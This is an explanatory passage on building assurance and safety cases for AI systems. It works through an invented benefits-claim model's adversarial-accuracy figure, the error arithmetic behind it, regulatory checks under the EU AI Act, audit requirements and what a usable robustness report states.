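In the US, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in a way that reflects the outcomes they expect in the real world. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it has to test it another way, such as by submitting cases and observing the outputs. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum for accuracy under attack. It also applies only to federal agencies, so a county that buys a child-welfare model doesn't have to follow it.

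## From a test result to a safety claim

The EU AI Act sets no pass mark for robustness, so a supplier whose model has an adversarial accuracy of 59.5% has to argue that this is good enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power present such arguments in an assurance case, also called a safety case when the claim is about safety.

The ISO/IEC (2011) standard on assurance cases lists their parts as a top-level claim about a system, a systematic argument for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind the argument. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to check against evidence. Some engineers draw the argument as a diagram. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes two kinds of diagram that show how the available evidence supports a claim, such as the claim that a system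 is tolerably safe.

A good safety case also records the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. Suppose a bridge's safety case relies on a load test. One defeater might be that the testers used lighter lorries than those that cross the bridge every day. The engineers then have to show that the doubt is mistaken, strengthen the bridge, or claim less.

### What the 59.5% supports

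The test report for the invented benefits model says "59.5% adversarial accuracy". Suppose the testers could change any two self-declared amounts by up to 5% each. The figure then directly supports this claim:

> Version 3 of the model answered 595 of 1,000 past claims correctly, both before and after one particular attack that could change any two self-declared amounts by up to 5%.

This is a statement about something that has already happened. It doesn't even establish that the model's adversarial accuracy is 59.5%, because a better attack might lower the figure. The benefits office needs a claim about the future, such as:

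> Over the next year, using version 3 to choose which claims to check will cause no more wrong payments and no more needless checks than the caseworkers' own choices would.

The office would have to measure the caseworkers' errors to make that comparison. It would need at least seven further premises to conclude that the model is safe to use in this sense.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Doubt that could defeat it |
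|---|---|---|
| Next year's claims will resemble the test claims | A silent trial on recent claims | The benefit rules change, or new kinds of people apply |
| The recorded answers are right | Fresh checks on a random sample | Officials investigated only people they already suspected |
| Claimants can't do much worse than the tested changes | A list of everyone who can alter a record, and how | People hide a partner or a second job |
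| A better attack within the same limits would find few more errors | A retest by outsiders, or a proof | The testers stopped searching too early |
| Few claimants manipulate their data | Thorough checks on random claims | Word gets round about which answers work |
| The live system gives the model the right records | A nightly comparison with the source files | A data feed returns zeros |
| Staff catch enough of the remaining errors | A trial in which staff see some altered scores | Nobody looks at the claims that the model clears |

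The 59.5% figure doesn't establish any of these premises, although details of the search behind it might help support the one about better attacks. The case needs all seven premises, so it can be fairly weak even if each one looks strong. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.95^7$, or about 70%.

When nobody can resolve a doubt, the supplier can narrow the claim. For example, a supplier that doesn't know how many people hide a partner could claim only that the model copes with misstated amounts, and the office could look for hidden partners another way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call this a constrained claim because it holds only within stated limits.

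### How many decisions go wrong

The importance of an attack success rate depends on how many people attack. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims and the model gets 85% of them right when nobody manipulates anything. If 2% of claimants manipulate their data, they account for about 170 of the 8,500 claims that the model would have got right. If 30% of those attacks succeed, 51 more decisions go wrong:

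$$
10{,}000 \times 0.85 \times 0.02 \times 0.30 = 51
$$

Suppose instead that nobody manipulates anything, but the population changes and ordinary accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. That adds 500 wrong decisions, almost ten times as many as in the manipulation scenario.

| What happens | Extra wrong decisions per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 2% of claimants manipulate their data | 51 |
| Ordinary accuracy falls from 85% to 80% | 500 |
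| 40% of claimants manipulate their data | 1,020 |

Attacks would add as many errors as the fall in accuracy if about 20% of claimants manipulated their data. The office can't learn from the robustness test whether the real share is higher or lower. The test provides only the 30% figure, and only for the attack the testers used. The 85% comes from an ordinary accuracy test, and the office can learn the other numbers only by checking real claims.

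Whether a defence is worth having can also depend on the share of claimants who manipulate their data. Suppose adversarial training would halve the attack success rate to 15% but lower ordinary accuracy by one point. Per 10,000 claims, the defended model makes about 74 more errors than the undefended one if 2% of claimants manipulate their data, and about 416 fewer if 40% do. The defence reduces total errors only if more than about 8% of claimants manipulate their data.

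The 30% is uncertain too, but this matters less. The testers attacked 850 claims, so the sampling error is about three percentage points, which puts the 51 errors between 46 and 56. The attack may also have missed some weaknesses, but in the earlier example a verifier proved that the answers on 520 of the 1,000 claims would stay right, so at most 330 of the 850 right answers can flip. Even at that rate, attacks by 2% of claimants would add only 66 errors, as long as the attacks stayed within the tested limits.

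The office would therefore learn much less from a better attack than from a thorough check of 500 random claims. If the check found 10 manipulated claims, the true share would probably be between about 1% and 4%, which means roughly 25 to 100 extra errors. The true share may be higher, because investigators will miss the best liars. It can also rise quickly, as it did in Colombia after officials received the poverty formula.

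The calculation assumes that manipulators are spread evenly among claimants, which is probably wrong because people whose claims would otherwise be caught have the most to gain. Suppose 130 of the model's 850 right answers were on bad claims that it caught, and the attack flipped 65 of those answers. The attack then succeeds half the time for the people most likely to try it. If all 170 manipulators come from this group, they add 85 errors instead of 51. On the other hand, real claimants know far less about the model than the testers did, and staff will correct some of its mistakes.

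### "No worse than" the people it replaces

The office's claim compares the model with caseworkers because nobody can say in the abstract how many errors would be acceptable. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal safety claim and offer a pattern for it, meaning a reusable outline of the argument and the evidence it needs. Their three other patterns cover risks that emerge only in testing, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds.

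The patterns were developed after a review of 112 studies, which found three recurring weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was or how large a difference would matter. Many didn't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and management after release.

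Lee and colleagues tried the marginal pattern on a government pilot that evaluates tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. There are no correct scores to compare with, so the team measured how inconsistent each pair of reviewers was on 200 synthetic cases. Inconsistency was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the model. Because 2.8% was below both the human pair's figure and a 5% limit, they concluded that the AI-based process could be safely adopted.

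The top-level claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, but the evidence supports a much smaller claim. The only numerical result is for inconsistency, and if the percentages are shares of the 200 cases, the difference between them is less than half a case. A consistent model can also be wrong. If the model and the person working with it both favoured big, familiar suppliers, they would agree very reliably despite that bias. The safety case also includes no results for bidders who try to steer the model, although a company with a contract at stake has an obvious motive to do so.

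The 5% limit is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two pairs but then compare it with the 2.8% itself. If it applies to the difference, the human and the model could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass.

A benefits office that used this pattern should run a silent trial with random checks, so that it can compare the model's errors with the caseworkers' errors instead of measuring how often the two agree. It should also ask whether the caseworkers are a good enough standard, because Amsterdam found that its own were biased.

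### From legal duties to checks and audits

An assurance case for a model in the EU also has to connect the evidence to the law. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties into 11 requirements, 48 smaller requirements and 66 checks. Seven of the checks cover accuracy, robustness and security under Article 15, including looking for drift in the data and finding out whether anyone has deliberately injected faults into the system.

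The check for attacks is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. It has no pass mark, so a provider could meet it whether its model keeps 70% of its right answers or 5%. A separate check on the technical documentation is more useful because it requires robustness evidence that a reader can trace to the system's risks and purpose.

Buscemi and colleagues classify only 13 of the 66 checks as tests. The other 53 are controls, such as policies, records and assigned responsibilities. They don't present the list as complete, and they expect particular sectors to add their own metrics. Their worked example is a system at the vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. Its entry for adversarial testing records that the developers tried synthetic attacks, but not how many succeeded.

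Auditors still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In a 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 papers, derived 43 requirements for robustness audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were in agreement. After the survey, they added a 44th requirement on outside components, such as another company's model or cloud service. If auditors can't examine such a component, they should explain how this limits their conclusion.

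They advise standards bodies to govern how a provider supports a robustness claim rather than fix a single test, metric or threshold. A standard would cover matters such as the definition of the claim, the minimum evidence, the auditor's access and competence, and the need for reassessment. Providers would choose a test and threshold to suit the domain and would have to justify their choice.

The 10,000-claim calculation supports this advice. The same 30% attack success rate adds 51 errors in one office and 1,020 in another, so any fixed limit on that rate would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Common metrics would still make similar models easier to compare. Of the practitioners, 83% agreed that audits should use standardised metrics where available, but 11% disagreed, the highest level of disagreement for any of the 43 requirements.

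The ratings are weak evidence that the requirements work, because nobody has tried them in real audits. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check data quality, and the survey didn't make anyone choose between requirements, as an auditor with two weeks and a small budget would have to. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that several auditors assess the same system to see whether the requirements lead them to similar conclusions.

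### What a usable report states

The phrase "59.5% adversarial accuracy" leaves out nearly everything that an auditor or a benefits office would need. A usable report on the invented model would contain at least the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 3 of the model, with the March 2027 release of the software that prepares its inputs |
| Threat model | The attacker sees the model's scores and can change any two self-declared amounts by up to 5% |
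| Attack and effort spent | An automated search with 10,000 tries per claim, then two weeks' work by an outside team |
| Validity rules | Only records that the claim form would accept, with totals that match their parts |
| Uncertainty | 59.5%, plus or minus three points for chance; proven minimum of 52% on the test claims |
| Results by group | Right answers flipped: 24% for employees, 49.5% for self-employed people |
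| Expiry conditions | Retraining, a change to the form or the benefit rules, a much stronger published attack, or 12 months |

The results by group come from the same 255 flips. If 650 of the right answers concerned employees and 200 concerned self-employed people, 156 flips in the first group (24%) and 99 in the second (49.5%) give an overall rate of 30%. An office that saw only the overall rate might not realise that the model is roughly twice as easy to mislead about self-employed people. It should also ask for the direction of the flips in each group.

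Owotogbe and colleagues advise that if limited resources reduce the number of tests, the conclusion should cover only what the testers assessed. For example, if testers had time for only 200 of the 1,000 claims, the margin of error would grow from three percentage points to about seven.

Setting expiry conditions takes some judgement. Owotogbe and colleagues treat a robustness conclusion as valid only while the conditions behind it last, but one of their respondents cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change. A new font on the claim form shouldn't trigger a retest, but a new question about savings probably should, because it gives claimants another answer to manipulate. Before the model goes live, the supplier should agree with the office on which changes require a retest, because at that point neither side has a reason to call an inconvenient change minor.

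### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People writing an assurance case start from its conclusion, so they may look only for evidence that supports it. The British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave made this criticism of safety cases in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Many of those involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and the document missed the main dangers.

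Defenders of assurance cases reply that a case should include the arguments against it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists dialectic (argument and counter-argument) among the changes to one of the standard notations, and the group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a chapter on it. Some engineers go further and recommend a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Someone writing a countercase for the benefits model might argue that claimants will soon learn which answers avoid a check, and might look for evidence by searching online forums for people already sharing those answers.

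This is a good reply if somebody other than the supplier raises the doubts. A supplier that raises its own doubts will tend to pick ones it can answer, much as the developers of failed image defences picked attacks their models could withstand. About 76% of the practitioners in the auditing survey agreed that robustness audits should include independent review.

The other common complaint is that assurance cases turn into paperwork. The current international standard does little to prevent this. It covers the structure and meaning of a case but, according to IEEE (2022), places no requirements on the quality of the contents. A well-organised case can therefore meet the standard with poor evidence. Long documents are also getting easier to produce. Lee and colleagues suggest having language models draft safety cases and people validate the results, but a busy office may be tempted to skip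 the validation.

One answer is to keep the case in proportion to the risk, and a respondent in the auditing survey warned against overburdening low-risk systems. The case for the benefits model could probably fit on a few pages, with the test reports attached. It should also list the results that would make the office stop using the model. For instance, the office might agree to pause if random checks suggested that more than 5% of claimants were manipulating their data. At 5%, with a 30% success rate, manipulation would cause about 128 extra errors per 10,000 claims. Caseworkers would then choose which claims to check until the supplier had produced new evidence.
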